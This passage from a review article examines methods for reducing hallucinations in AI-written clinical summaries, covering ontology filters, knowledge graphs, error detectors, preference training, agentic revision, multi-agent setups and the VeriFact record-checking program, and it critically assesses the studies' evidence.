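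Requiring one valid concept is a weak test of a whole record, since the rest could still contain invented drugs. The gate did ensure that records were complete, but models trained on the records that passed did not improve comparably on real lung cancer notes. Challa and colleagues describe the Montréal method as restricting the model's vocabulary to tokens consistent with the ontology. That would be a hard constraint, but the beam scores do not impose one.

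A source gate would still let through the diabetes error in the table, the withdrawn thumb splint from the census, and any drug name the speech recogniser had transcribed incorrectly.

### Filtering radiology findings before summarising them

A system can use an ontology to select the generator's input instead of steering the generator itself. *A Modular Hybrid Transformer Framework for Trustworthy Radiology Report Summarization* (Pourgholamali, Patti and Aliberti, 2026) describes one such system, developed at the Politecnico di Torino. It turns the findings section of a chest X-ray report, which describes the image in detail, into the impression, a short diagnostic summary.

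In the first stage, the BERTSUM model scores each sentence for relevance and keeps those above a threshold. In the second, SciSpaCy, a biomedical text-processing library, links terms to UMLS concepts. A filter then keeps anatomical sites, diseases, signs and symptoms, diagnostic procedures, and descriptions of severity. It also keeps negations such as "without" and expressions of doubt such as "possible", so that it does not reverse or overstate a finding. In the third stage, BART, a language model the researchers trained on pairs of findings and impressions, writes the summary using beam search with four beams.

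The dataset contained 3,955 reports from Indiana University, a tenth of which were held back for the final test. The full pipeline scored 58.19 on ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap in single words with the radiologists' impressions, compared with 13.96 for BERTSUM alone, which copies sentences. BERTScore, which estimates similarity of meaning, rose from 0.855 to 0.929.

Pourgholamali and colleagues conclude that the pipeline reduces hallucinations, but neither metric measures them directly. "Pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" differ by one word and mean opposite things. The claim is even harder to support because the baseline copies sentences from the findings, so it is unlikely to add unsupported facts, and the researchers describe its output as fully grounded in the source. They acknowledge that they used neither expert review nor RadGraph, a tool that compares the clinical content of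 radiology reports. They also report no results without the UMLS filter, so its contribution is unknown.

The filter cannot prevent a summary from changing the location or certainty of a finding, as the researchers' example shows. The findings describe increased markings in both lungs, and blunted angles at the edge of the lungs that may represent a trace of fluid. In the generated impression, the possible fluid is "bilateral", a word that the findings use only for the markings. The plural "angles" may justify this, but the findings do not state it. The impression also changes "no definite consolidation" to no consolidation. Every concept in the impression is valid and occurs in the source, so even a filter that checked concepts against the source would admit both changes.

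The filter could also remove important information. The listed concept types include neither drugs nor medical devices, so the filter might drop a badly placed tube from the input unless another rule preserves it. BART doesn't receive the original findings, so it could not restore the tube. Asgari and colleagues' fact-extraction experiment had the same weakness. A hospital using the method for visit notes would at least have to add drugs and allergies to the list.

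### Adding a knowledge graph to a shortened note

*ConTextual* (Piya and Beheshti, 2025) also shortens the source, but then adds information from a knowledge graph. The system selects which tokens to keep using a language model's attention weights, which measure how strongly the model connects each token with the others. The graph links diagnoses, medications and treatments from the clinical records of the same group of patients. The system uses the patient's identifier to retrieve related entries and attaches them to the shortened note. A one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 then writes the summary.

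The evaluation measured overlap and similarity with reference summaries on hospital notes from MIMIC-IV and on a collection of patient–doctor conversations. A small Gemma model also rated factual consistency from 1 to 5. On the hospital notes, the rating was 3.89 for Llama alone, 3.77 with token filtering, and 4.55 with filtering and the graph. On the conversations, it was 4.06, 3.84, and 4.67. Filtering alone lowered the ratings slightly, but adding the graph raised them above those for Llama alone. However, the Gemma model compared each summary with the reference summary, not with the source, so the ratings do not directly measure faithfulness.

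A graph of patients' own data could support a source gate, but ConTextual only adds the data to the input and does not check the output. Its retrieval formula also requires only the first of two linked entries to belong to the patient. Taken literally, the formula could add metformin to the input for a patient with diabetes because other patients in the graph take it. The paper describes the retrieved entries as specific to the patient, so the implementation may be stricter.

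### Moving the check to the source

In 2026 the same two researchers built *AgenticSum*, which uses no external knowledge. It checks each sentence of a draft against the source note and rewrites any that the note doesn't support. An LLM judge rated hallucination in its MIMIC-IV summaries at 1.88 on a scale from 1 to 5, where lower is better. The graph-based ConTextual scored 2.08, only slightly better than the 2.11 of a plain but larger Llama model with three billion parameters.

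ConTextual, however, was rated higher for factual consistency, at 4.55 compared with 4.01 for AgenticSum. But ConTextual's figures are identical to those in the 2025 paper, where a different judge compared the summaries with references. The researchers probably carried them over, in which case the two ratings are not comparable.

In a survey, 23 people rated drafts and AgenticSum's revisions in three cases. The average severity of hallucinations fell from about 3.9 to 2.0 out of 5. All three drafts contained hallucinations, so the survey does not measure how often the system makes a correct sentence wrong.

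*AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy in recorded speech, prompts a model to write a clinical note from a fixed list of statements that the system has already extracted from the conversation. The model may include only statements that the transcript supports, and it must attach an exact quotation to each. Ordinary software can check whether the quotation appears in the transcript, but not whether it supports the statement. The prompt also tells the model to record the final state after any corrections, which is the right instruction for the withdrawn splint.

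Checking a summary's concepts against the source depends on the program that identifies those concepts. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* uses MedCAT to link concepts in both the source and the summary, and flags those without a match. If MedCAT misses a drug in the source but finds it in the summary, the drug is wrongly flagged. If it misses the drug in both, the drug goes unchecked.

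Replacing a specialised linking program with a general-purpose LLM may introduce more errors. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) found that leading models invented codes when they mapped clinical text to SNOMED CT, and performed significantly worse than specialised linking methods. Some of the wrong codes were obsolete or came from other ontologies. Telling the models exactly which words to link increased the hallucinations. The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells medical language software, so they have an interest in the comparison. Looking up each code in the ontology can catch codes that do not exist, but it cannot catch a valid code for the wrong drug.

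## Using an error detector to train or correct the summariser

An ontology can steer a model's wording, but it contains no information about the errors the model makes. An error detector marks suspect passages in finished drafts. Developers can use those marks to train the model to make fewer errors, or have a model rewrite each draft before a clinician sees it. The results of both methods depend on which errors the detector can find.

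### Expert labels for patient summaries

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, released what they believed was the first public dataset of labelled hallucinations in clinical summaries. They worked with discharge instructions, which explain a hospital stay to the patient in plain language, and treated the Brief Hospital Course as the only source. Two sixth-year medical students labelled 100 summaries by doctors and 100 by language models.

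The students marked the shortest passage that was wrong. If a summary described the patient as "on antibiotics" but the source mentioned only blood thinners, they marked the word "antibiotics". Nine labels covered unsupported content, such as conditions, procedures, medications and times. Two more covered contradictions of the source and medically false statements. General advice, such as taking medications as prescribed, did not count as an error.

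The doctors' summaries contained 286 errors by this standard, including 52 unsupported conditions, 34 medications and 19 procedures. Most were probably not mistakes, because a doctor may know things from seeing the patient or from other parts of the chart. But a model trained on these summaries is given only the hospital course, so it learns to add details that its source lacks.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on 100 of the doctors' summaries. (Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of one task.) They then repeated the training with the same summaries after removing or replacing every labelled error. On 20 new cases, the average number of hallucinations fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary. Across the 20 summaries, unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1. The summaries stayed about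 the same length and left out about as many key facts as before (3.73 on average, compared with 3.77), so the improvement did not come from writing less.

The sample is small. A difference this large would occur by chance about one time in seven, if one ignores that both models summarised the same cases. GPT-4 made 0.40 errors per summary with five cleaned examples in its prompt, only slightly fewer than the 0.45 it made with no examples. With five original examples, it made 0.70. These models are obsolete, but a 2026 experiment confirmed that a newer model can still learn faults from doctors' summaries.

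The dataset also showed how hard it is to detect errors automatically. On the model-written summaries, MedCAT, the concept-linking program that the Montréal researchers also used, had a recall of 20.3% and a precision of 3.4%. GPT-4 had a recall of 21.5% and a precision of 13.0%. Even the two students had independently found the same error in only 59% of cases.

### Turning corrections into training pairs

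Cleaning summaries by hand is slow. The labelling alone took each student about 70 hours. *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, published in May 2026, uses software instead of the experts.

A model first writes a summary of the hospital course, and a detector then puts tags around suspect passages. The researchers tried two detectors, MedCAT, which flags concepts it cannot match to the source, and an LLM given detailed labelling instructions and the same eleven error types.

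The summarising model then receives the source and the tagged draft. It is instructed to correct or remove tagged text that the source does not support, keep tagged text that is accurate, and add any important fact that is missing. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until no flags remain or the process reaches a fixed limit.

A hospital could use the revised summary as it is, but the researchers also used the revisions for training. They paired each first draft with a revision that had fewer hallucinations and treated the revision as the better text, so nobody had to label the pairs.

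*Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used similar training, but treated the reference summary as the better text and a hallucinated summary as the worse one. If reference summaries contain as many unsupported details as the 2024 labels suggest, this training rewards some of the errors it is meant to prevent.

### The training objective

The pairs feed into direct preference optimisation, a training method from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model to score texts, then trained the language model to earn high scores without moving too far from its original behaviour. If r(x, y) is the score of summary y for source x, the best model under this trade-off is

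π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the original model, β sets the penalty for moving away from it, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

A common model of preferences, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that the probability of preferring one text to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Z(x) is the same for both summaries of a source, so it cancels out, which is convenient because it is very expensive to compute. With y⁺ for the revision and y⁻ for the first draft, the loss for one pair is

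L = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log [π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] ),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all pairs. No separate reward model is needed.

At the start, π and π₀ are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the revision and halves that of the draft, the expression in the outer brackets becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order have the most influence on the next adjustment.

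The formula doesn't refer to hallucinations, so the model learns whatever distinguishes the revisions from the drafts, including differences in length, style or completeness. If revisions tend to be shorter because the detector's flags led to deletions, the model may learn to write less.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, dealt with this problem when they trained a model to answer general questions. For preference training, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10%. They also tried a different kind of training, in which the model earns a reward for each answer it writes, and found that rewarding factual precision alone produced shorter, less detailed answers. Their final reward was

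R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB,

where T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that a checker supports, and B is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ control how much detail and overall quality count. With this reward, the hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average, while the answers contained 23% more supported facts. A clinical version would also need to weight facts by importance.

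### Fewer unsupported claims, but as many contradictions

The 2026 clinical study did not match its pairs for length or report how long the summaries were. It did have clinicians assess relevance, which in the 2024 scheme depends on how many key facts a summary includes. The clinicians did not know which method had produced each summary. The table gives their error counts and average relevance scores, out of 5, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

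| Method | All errors | Unsupported conditions | Unsupported medications | Contradicted facts | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 29 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 15 | 8 | 7 | 3.03 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 4.20 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 4.13 |
| Revision with the LLM detector | 22 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3.95 |
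| Preference training with MedCAT | 15 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3.90 |

Fine-tuning on the clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the number of errors, the clearest result in the table. This fits the 2024 finding that models trained on such summaries learn to add details.

Preference training roughly halved the number of errors, from 29 to 15. If it had no effect, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twenty. Revision with the LLM detector reduced errors from 29 to 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper does not give the number of summaries, but the scores are consistent with 20 per method, each rated by two people. It also describes the reported version of each method as the best one, and picking the best of several versions tends to make a method look better than it is.

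The relevance scores give no sign that the trained model made fewer errors by leaving out key facts. On the 2024 scale, a score of 4 corresponds to one missing key fact, so the trained model left out fewer than the plain prompt did. The detector was probably not the reason. Revision without a detector had the highest relevance score, probably because the instructions ask the model to add missing facts. Scores with a detector were only slightly lower.

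All of the reduction came from unsupported content, which fell from 21 errors to 7. Contradicted facts stayed at 8, more than half of the remaining errors. Yet the model could correct contradictions when it reread the source, since revision with MedCAT left only one and revision without a detector left two. MedCAT handles negation poorly, so these corrections may not have reached the training pairs if the researchers chose pairs by its error count. It may also be easier for a model to learn a general habit, such as adding less, than to read each source more accurately.

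Revision can also add errors. When summaries were revised without a detector, the number of unsupported medications rose from 1 to 6. These numbers are tiny, but an instruction to add missing medications is a plausible cause of the increase.

Training also cut the errors of a smaller Llama model, with 3 billion parameters, from 26 to 13. Errors from Google's Gemma 3, with 4 billion parameters, fell only from 15 to 13. A single clinician counted the errors for these two models, and an LLM judge scored the quality of their summaries.

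### Correcting the draft without training

*AgenticSum* revises each draft without changing the model, so a hospital needs no training data. It divides the work among "agents", which are separate steps with their own instructions. It first selects sentences from the source, then writes a draft from them, flags weakly supported sentences and revises those.

The selection step uses attention weights, as ConTextual did, but scores whole sentences. For a sentence of T tokens and a model with H attention heads, the published importance score is the sum of all the weights divided by H · T. But in a standard language model, the weights for each token add up to 1 within each head, so the sum is always H · T and every sentence scores 1. The published examples show sentences being dropped, so the software must calculate something else.

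In one of those examples, the source records an allergy to iodine contrast dye. The selection step drops that line, and the draft does not mention the allergy. The revision step works from the same shortened source, so it cannot restore the allergy.

To flag sentences in the draft, the system combines two signals. One is the share of attention that the model paid to the source while writing, as opposed to the words it had already written. For a generated token y, it is

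a(y) = (1/H) Σ [attention to source tokens / attention to all tokens],

where the sum runs over the attention heads. The system averages this value over each sentence. The other signal is a yes-or-no verdict from a language model on whether the source entails the sentence, without any clinical inference. The system flags a sentence if the verdict is no or if the attention score is below a threshold.

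Attention to the source is not evidence that the model interpreted it correctly. A model may attend strongly to the source while changing "mother had diabetes" to "patient has diabetes", so the entailment check has to catch the error.

After each revision, the system checks the summary again. Let F(t) be the set of flagged sentences in round t and A(t) the average attention score. The process stops when nothing is flagged or when at least one of these conditions holds:

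- |A(t) − A(t−1)| < ε, so the attention score has stopped changing
- F(t) \ F(t−1) is empty, so the latest round flagged no new sentence
- t has reached the maximum number of rounds

The rule about new sentences can let errors through. If a revision leaves a false sentence unchanged, the sentence is still flagged but no longer counts as new, so the process can stop and release the summary with the error in it. A safer design would delete the sentence or show the flag to the clinician.

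### What the revisions improved

The LLM judge's hallucination ratings improved less on summaries of doctor–patient conversations than on hospital notes. On the conversations, the rating went from 2.20 for the plain Llama model to 2.08. Completeness improved by about 0.2 points on both datasets. The judge was a small Llama model from the same family as the summariser. The differences are also small compared with the variation between summaries.

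The developers also tested the steps separately on hospital notes, using BLEU-2, which measures overlap in single words and word pairs with a reference summary. Selection alone lowered the score from 7.17 to 5.61. Adding revision raised it to 7.85, and the full system with the stopping rule reached 12.61. This suggests the later steps matter most, but word overlap does not measure hallucination, and the developers did not publish hallucination ratings for the separate steps.

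In the survey of 23 people, 78% to 91%, depending on the case, identified the unrevised draft as having more hallucinations. Only four gave a medical degree as their qualification, although some of the four with doctorates may also have been physicians. The survey did not cover missing facts.

In one published example, a man with severe depression had been suicidal the night before, with a plan to poison himself with carbon monoxide. The draft summary omits this and adds a history of car accidents that is not in the note. Revision removes the car accidents, and the hallucination score improves from 4.2 to 1.8 and the factual consistency score from 2.1 to 4.3. However, the revised version still does not mention the suicidal thoughts, which are the most important fact about the patient.

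The revision also keeps a statement that the patient's thinking is "linear and goal-directed", which does not appear in the printed note. The detector should have flagged it under the system's own strict standard. A psychiatrist could read the sentence as an examination finding.

*The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, from the AI scribe vendor Abridge, describes a similar system. A detector trained on more than 50,000 examples rates how well the transcript and record support each claim, and explains its rating. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the system changes the drug in the note to Lexapro. The company reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims in an internal test, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, which is now an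 old model. It does not report how often the detector flagged supported claims or how often the corrections were right. The test included deliberately altered claims, which may be easier to catch than a scribe's natural errors.

### Whether more agents help

If one model misses its own errors, several models might catch them. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, tested this idea in October 2026 by comparing a single model with three arrangements of several copies of it:

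- **Panel:** a diagnostician, a pharmacist and a fact-checker answer separately, and a moderator keeps only the conclusions that at least two of them support.
- **Debate:** three agents read and respond to each other's answers over two rounds, and another agent writes the final answer.
- **Hierarchy:** three agents propose answers, three more improve on them, and a final agent combines the results.

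Each arrangement ran with four models on 200 items from each of three tasks: answering medical exam questions, answering questions about patients' discharge notes, and looking for unsupported statements in the 2024 summaries. An LLM judge checked the individual claims in the models' explanations of their answers.

The extra agents often improved the answers, scoring higher than the single model in 23 of 36 comparisons. GPT-5.4-mini's score for finding unsupported statements rose from 0.415 to 0.497. However, the extra agents reduced hallucinations in only four comparisons, all with GPT-5.4-mini, and increased them in eight, spread over the other three models. In the remaining 24, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

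The table shows the average share of hallucinated claims on the exam questions for the models at the two extremes. The study does not report costs, so the number of model calls is inferred from its design.

| Arrangement | Calls per item | GPT-5.4-mini | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1 | 15.3% | 29.7% |
| Panel | 4 | 13.1% | 32.6% |
| Debate | 7 or 10 | 14.3% | 35.1% |
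| Hierarchy | 7 | 13.6% | 32.5% |

The number of calls for the debate depends on whether the agents' initial answers count as a round. Later agents also process more text, so the computation grows faster than the number of calls. *ConfAgents* (2025) found that a multi-agent consultation on medical exam questions could take nearly 50 times as long as a single model, often with a marginal gain in accuracy. *MedAgentBoard* (2025) found the clearest benefits in work that divides into smaller tasks, such as automating a clinical workflow.

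Increasing the number of agents from three to seven made almost no difference. But when GPT-5.4-mini replaced only the last agent, which combined the answers from the small Llama agents, the share of claims that contradicted medical references fell from 14.8% to 4.4%. GPT-5.4-mini alone had a rate of 4.2%, so the Llama agents added cost without reducing errors. A hospital with access to a better model should try that model alone first.

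The panel can also miss errors in a summary because its moderator must discard anything that only one specialist flagged. The pharmacist is told to concentrate on medications and the diagnostician on diagnoses, so the pharmacist may be the only one to notice an invented drug, and the panel would then ignore it. A vote makes more sense when all the agents look for the same errors.

These results apply only indirectly to clinical notes, because none of the tasks involved writing one. In the two tasks based on patient documents, the reported rates count only claims that contradict the source or each other, so they exclude claims the source doesn't mention, such as an invented allergy.

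### Whether a model can use the flags

Jang and colleagues also tested whether models improve when they are shown the errors the judge flagged in their answers and then answer the same item again. GPT-5.4-mini cut its contradictions of medical references by 53% and its claims that contradicted patient documents by 22%. The small Llama model did not measurably improve on either. On the questions about discharge notes, its pairs of claims that contradicted each other rose from 17 to 25.

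The result raises a doubt about *AgenticSum*, which used the same Llama model. The experiments differ, because *AgenticSum* edits an existing draft, while the models in the other test wrote a new answer without seeing the old one. Still, anyone planning to revise with a small model should first check that it can act on the flags. Preference training may suit such a model better, since it halved this Llama model's errors in the clinicians' count, though on a different task.

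### When one detector both corrects and scores

A detector can only help correct the errors it finds. Suppose a set of drafts contains 60 invented drugs, all of which the detector flags, and 40 reversed negations, all of which it misses. If revision removes every flagged claim, the true number of errors falls from 100 to 40, but the detector's count falls from 60 to zero. If the revision also introduces ten new reversed negations, the detector's count is still zero.

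Training on the revisions makes the errors that the detector misses harder to notice. The trained model stops inventing drugs but still reverses negations, which the detector does not flag. The detector caught 60% of the original model's errors but catches none of the trained model's. A hospital that used it as a final safety check would have no protection against the remaining errors.

False flags can also introduce errors into the training data. If MedCAT wrongly flags a drug that the patient does take, the revising model's instructions allow it to keep the entry. If it deletes the entry instead, the summariser learns from that training pair to prefer leaving the drug out.

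*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how optimising a system against a flawed score can hide unchanged or worse performance, whether one trains the model, selects among its outputs or revises its prompt. A hospital that generates several drafts and keeps the one with the fewest flagged errors therefore takes the same risk, even though it trains no model.

The studies differ in how well they guard against this. The preference-training study is the most convincing because clinicians counted the errors. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) used an automatic measure, DocLens, both to train its model and to score the results, but added a separate evaluation by GPT-5, which also found fewer hallucinations and omissions. In the experiment where models saw their own errors, the judge that had flagged the errors also scored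 the new answers, so some of GPT-5.4-mini's improvement may reflect wording that this judge accepts.

A different judge model helps only if it doesn't share the detector's weaknesses. In a stronger test, clinicians would read a sample of summaries from before and after correction, including passages the detector did not flag. They would also need to look for missing facts, such as the suicidal thoughts in the *AgenticSum* example.

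Even the clinicians' counts depend on which text they check the summary against. For both the 2024 labels and the 2026 study, that text was the Brief Hospital Course alone, so a medication recorded only elsewhere in the chart counted as unsupported. A model trained on these judgements may learn to leave out true facts, unless the detector can check them against the full patient record.

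## Checking a draft against the patient's record

VeriFact, a fact-checking program from Stanford, splits a draft into single statements, searches the patient's stored notes for relevant passages, and has an LLM judge whether those passages support each statement. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested it on summaries of hospital stays. At best, it agreed with a consensus of clinicians on 92.7% of the sentences in AI-written summaries. Agreement was about 79% on summaries by doctors, who knew things that the stored notes lacked, even when the program only had to separate supported statements from all others.

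### From a draft to a verdict

Llama 3.1 70B first splits the draft into atomic claims. In other runs, ordinary software splits it into sentences. The program splits the patient's earlier notes in the same way and stores the resulting facts in a database, with the type and date of each fact's source note.

For each claim, the program searches this database by meaning and by shared words. It merges the two lists of results and removes exact duplicates. A second model, the reranker, then reads the claim together with each candidate fact and scores how relevant the fact is. The judge, again Llama 3.1, receives up to 50 of the highest-scoring facts and gives one of three verdicts with a reason. "Supported" means the facts fully back the claim. "Not Supported" covers claims that the facts contradict or back only in part, and "Not Addressed" covers claims they don't mention.

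One of the printed examples concerns a 77-year-old man with infected bile ducts. According to the AI-written summary, staff intubated him (put a breathing tube into his windpipe) because his septic shock was getting worse. But the facts retrieved from the nursing notes show that staff intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly after he returned to intensive care. The judge marked the claim Not Supported. A checker that looked only for matching concepts would have passed it, because the man was in septic shock and did have a breathing tube.

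Splitting a draft into claims can also create errors. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had not found. The model extracted the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which that test cannot detect. A flag on that claim would result from an error in the checking process, not in the draft.

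Llama 3.1 also wrote the AI summaries in the test, so the writer and the judge may share blind spots.

### What the clinicians' consensus can establish

The test used the records of 100 patients from MIMIC-III. Each patient had two versions of the Brief Hospital Course, the doctor's original and one that Llama 3.1 wrote from the stored notes. Together these yielded 13,290 statements. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each statement without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it. The group spent 1,618 hours on the task, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. The majority verdict became the ground truth, and additional physicians settled the 478 cases in which the three clinicians gave three different verdicts.

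| Text and unit | Agreement between clinicians | The same, if at least one chose Not Supported | VeriFact's best agreement with the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written, atomic claims | 88.5% | 34.0% | 88.8% |
| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 31.4% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, atomic claims | 73.3% | 33.2% | 79.2% (two verdicts) |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | 32.1% | 78.5% (two verdicts) |

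For the figures marked "two verdicts", Chung and colleagues merged Not Supported with Not Addressed.

Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text* reports a best agreement of 93.2% for the version of the study published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. The researchers' dataset page, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026), gives the final number of statements as 13,070 and lists nine judge models, some of which reason before they answer. A better judge may explain the extra half point. The researchers also tried 54 combinations of models and settings, and picking the highest score from that many will slightly overstate how well the winning combination performs.

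Even on the same statements, VeriFact's agreement rate and the clinicians' measure different things. The clinicians' rate is how often one fallible person agrees with another, while VeriFact's is how often the program agrees with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes. Open Source For You concludes that VeriFact is more consistent than human reviewers because its 93.2% is higher than the clinicians' 88.5%. The preprint makes a similar comparison, between VeriFact's result on sentences and the clinicians' result on atomic claims.

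A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that there are two possible verdicts and that each clinician independently gives the right one with probability p. Two clinicians then agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

Agreement of 88.5% on atomic claims implies that a single clinician would match the truth about 94% of the time, compared with 88.8% for VeriFact. For sentences, the estimate for a clinician is just under 92%, about a point below VeriFact's result. These estimates are rough because clinicians may share mistakes, but they suggest that VeriFact is close to one clinician on sentences and somewhat worse on atomic claims.

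The consensus is least reliable for unsupported statements, which are the ones a checker is meant to find. When at least one of the three clinicians chose Not Supported, agreement fell to between 31% and 34%. Agreement on this measure is 33% when two clinicians agree and the third differs, because only one of the three possible pairs matches. The published counts imply that all three clinicians chose Not Supported for only about 7% of the statements that any of them marked that way.

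The task explains some of this disagreement. A clinician can confirm a statement by finding one passage that supports it, but has to search the whole record to be sure that no such passage exists. Clinicians also differ in how much of a statement they expect the record to support.

A majority vote overrules a lone objection, even a correct one. If only one of three clinicians had found the nursing notes about the intubation, the consensus would have accepted septic shock as the cause, and VeriFact's correct answer would have been counted as an error. The consensus can also wrongly reject a statement when two clinicians overlook a supporting passage that the third finds. The agreement figures therefore show that VeriFact usually recognises supported statements, but they are weak evidence of how many unsupported ones it catches.

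### When the author knows more than the record

MIMIC-III contains notes from intensive care and reports from radiology and cardiology, but it lacks notes from other wards, the emergency department and outpatient clinics. The doctors who wrote the original summaries could read the missing notes and had talked to patients and colleagues, while Llama 3.1 had only the stored notes. The doctors' summaries are therefore a natural test of how a checker behaves when the record is incomplete.

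VeriFact was particularly poor at distinguishing Not Supported from Not Addressed in these summaries. Merging the two verdicts raised its agreement with the consensus by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%.

The two kinds of summary also differ in how they are written. Doctors write in fragments and include questions and instructions, so 19.8% of the sentences in their summaries made no complete, checkable claim. Rewriting the text as atomic claims cut that share to 0.4%, so the 79.2% for atomic claims better reflects the effect of the incomplete record.

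Chung and colleagues expect a similar fall when clinicians edit an AI-written draft and add what they know. This is a drawback in a safety check, because the edits may be the most accurate part of the note.

A claim with no trace in the record may be an invention or new information. Suppose a patient tells a nurse about a penicillin allergy and nobody has entered it yet. A summary that mentions the allergy is correct, but a checker that has only the record should mark the claim Not Addressed. It should do the same if a model invents a penicillin allergy for another patient. The nurse or a transcript of the conversation could distinguish the two cases, but a better checker with the same record could not. Deleting every claim marked Not Addressed would remove some inventions and also the newest facts about the patient.

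A verdict of contradiction suggests that the draft needs correcting, while a verdict of absence calls for a question to the clinician. VeriFact tends to mark absent details Not Supported. In the summary of the man with infected bile ducts, neither his vomiting nor a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, appeared in the retrieved facts. The judge marked the vomiting Not Addressed and the cardiomyopathy Not Supported. A doctor who sees only "Not Supported" might think that the record rules the disease out.

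Most of an AI scribe's visit note covers what the patient reports and the doctor decides that day, so the patient's record usually lacks the information needed to check it. A checker for such notes needs the transcript as its main reference. Checking against the record is even harder for new patients. Chung and colleagues warn that if a hospital has not imported these patients' earlier records, VeriFact will mark a large share of a correct text as Not Addressed.

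### Facts that the search does not find

A fact can be in the record and still not reach the judge. If the judge receives only the top 50 search results and the only mention of a drug ranks 51st, the judge has the same evidence as if the drug were missing from the record.

The number of retrieved facts affected VeriFact's results more than any other setting. Chung and colleagues tried 5, 10, 25 and 50. As the number rose, many verdicts changed, more often than not to match the consensus. Results were still improving at 50, the most the researchers' hardware allowed. Searching the patient's whole record also worked better than searching only the current admission.

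Hospital notes contain a lot of copied text, which can crowd out other facts. VeriFact removes only exact duplicates. In the intubation example, the 23 facts that the judge received for the claim included two that differed only in whether the patient "was intubated for the procedure" or "procedures".

The limit on the number of facts may also explain why sentences did better than atomic claims. When the program checked sentences, it also retrieved sentences. A sentence contains about 2.2 atomic claims on average, so fifty sentences gave the judge about twice as much information as fifty atomic claims. The preprint did not test atomic claims against retrieved sentences, so it doesn't show which unit is better for dividing up the draft.

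A hospital could reduce missed facts by adding a second, simpler search. Before the program reports that the record does not mention a drug, ordinary software could look for the drug's generic and brand names in every note and in the medication list. This would not help with claims that have no fixed name to search for, such as the reason for an intubation.

### Dates and corrected errors

Chung and colleagues gave the judge the retrieved facts in three formats. One listed them by relevance, without dates. Another put them in chronological order with the date and time of each note. The third was also chronological but gave times relative to discharge, such as "4 days 15 hours ago", because MIMIC-III moves all dates to the years 2100 to 2200 to disguise patients' identities.

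None of the formats was clearly better, and the researchers concluded that the judge seemed insensitive to order and time. Perhaps few statements in the test depended on dates, or perhaps the judge made little use of the dates it had. The second possibility would be worrying for medication lists, because a drug that belongs on the list in March may not belong there in June. Separating these explanations would require a test with pairs of records that differ only in their dates.

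The program also treats every stored note as true. When clinicians discover an error, they usually record the correction in a new note and leave the old one in the record. Chung and colleagues warn that VeriFact can still retrieve the old statement and count it as a fact. For example, if testing has ruled out a patient's penicillin allergy but ten earlier notes still list it, a draft that repeats the allergy could get the verdict Supported. The researchers did not measure how often this happens. The clinicians who set the ground truth worked from the same notes, so an uncorrected error in them would have misled the clinicians too.

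### A graph of each patient's record

Two later checkers organise the record differently. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) builds a separate knowledge graph for each patient. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation* (Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the LLM judge with fixed rules. The three systems were tested too differently to rank them.

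| | VeriFact | CuraView | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the record | Sentences or atomic claims | Linked diagnoses, drugs and results | Claims split into four fields |
| What gives the verdict | LLM | LLM trained on planted errors | Similarity score and rules |
| Test material | 13,290 statements, 100 patients | 1,103 sentences, 50 patients | 3,786 claims, 104 summaries |
| Errors in the test | Natural | Planted | Apparently natural |
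| Source of the labels | Three clinicians per statement | The program that planted the errors | Clinician review of the checker's verdicts |

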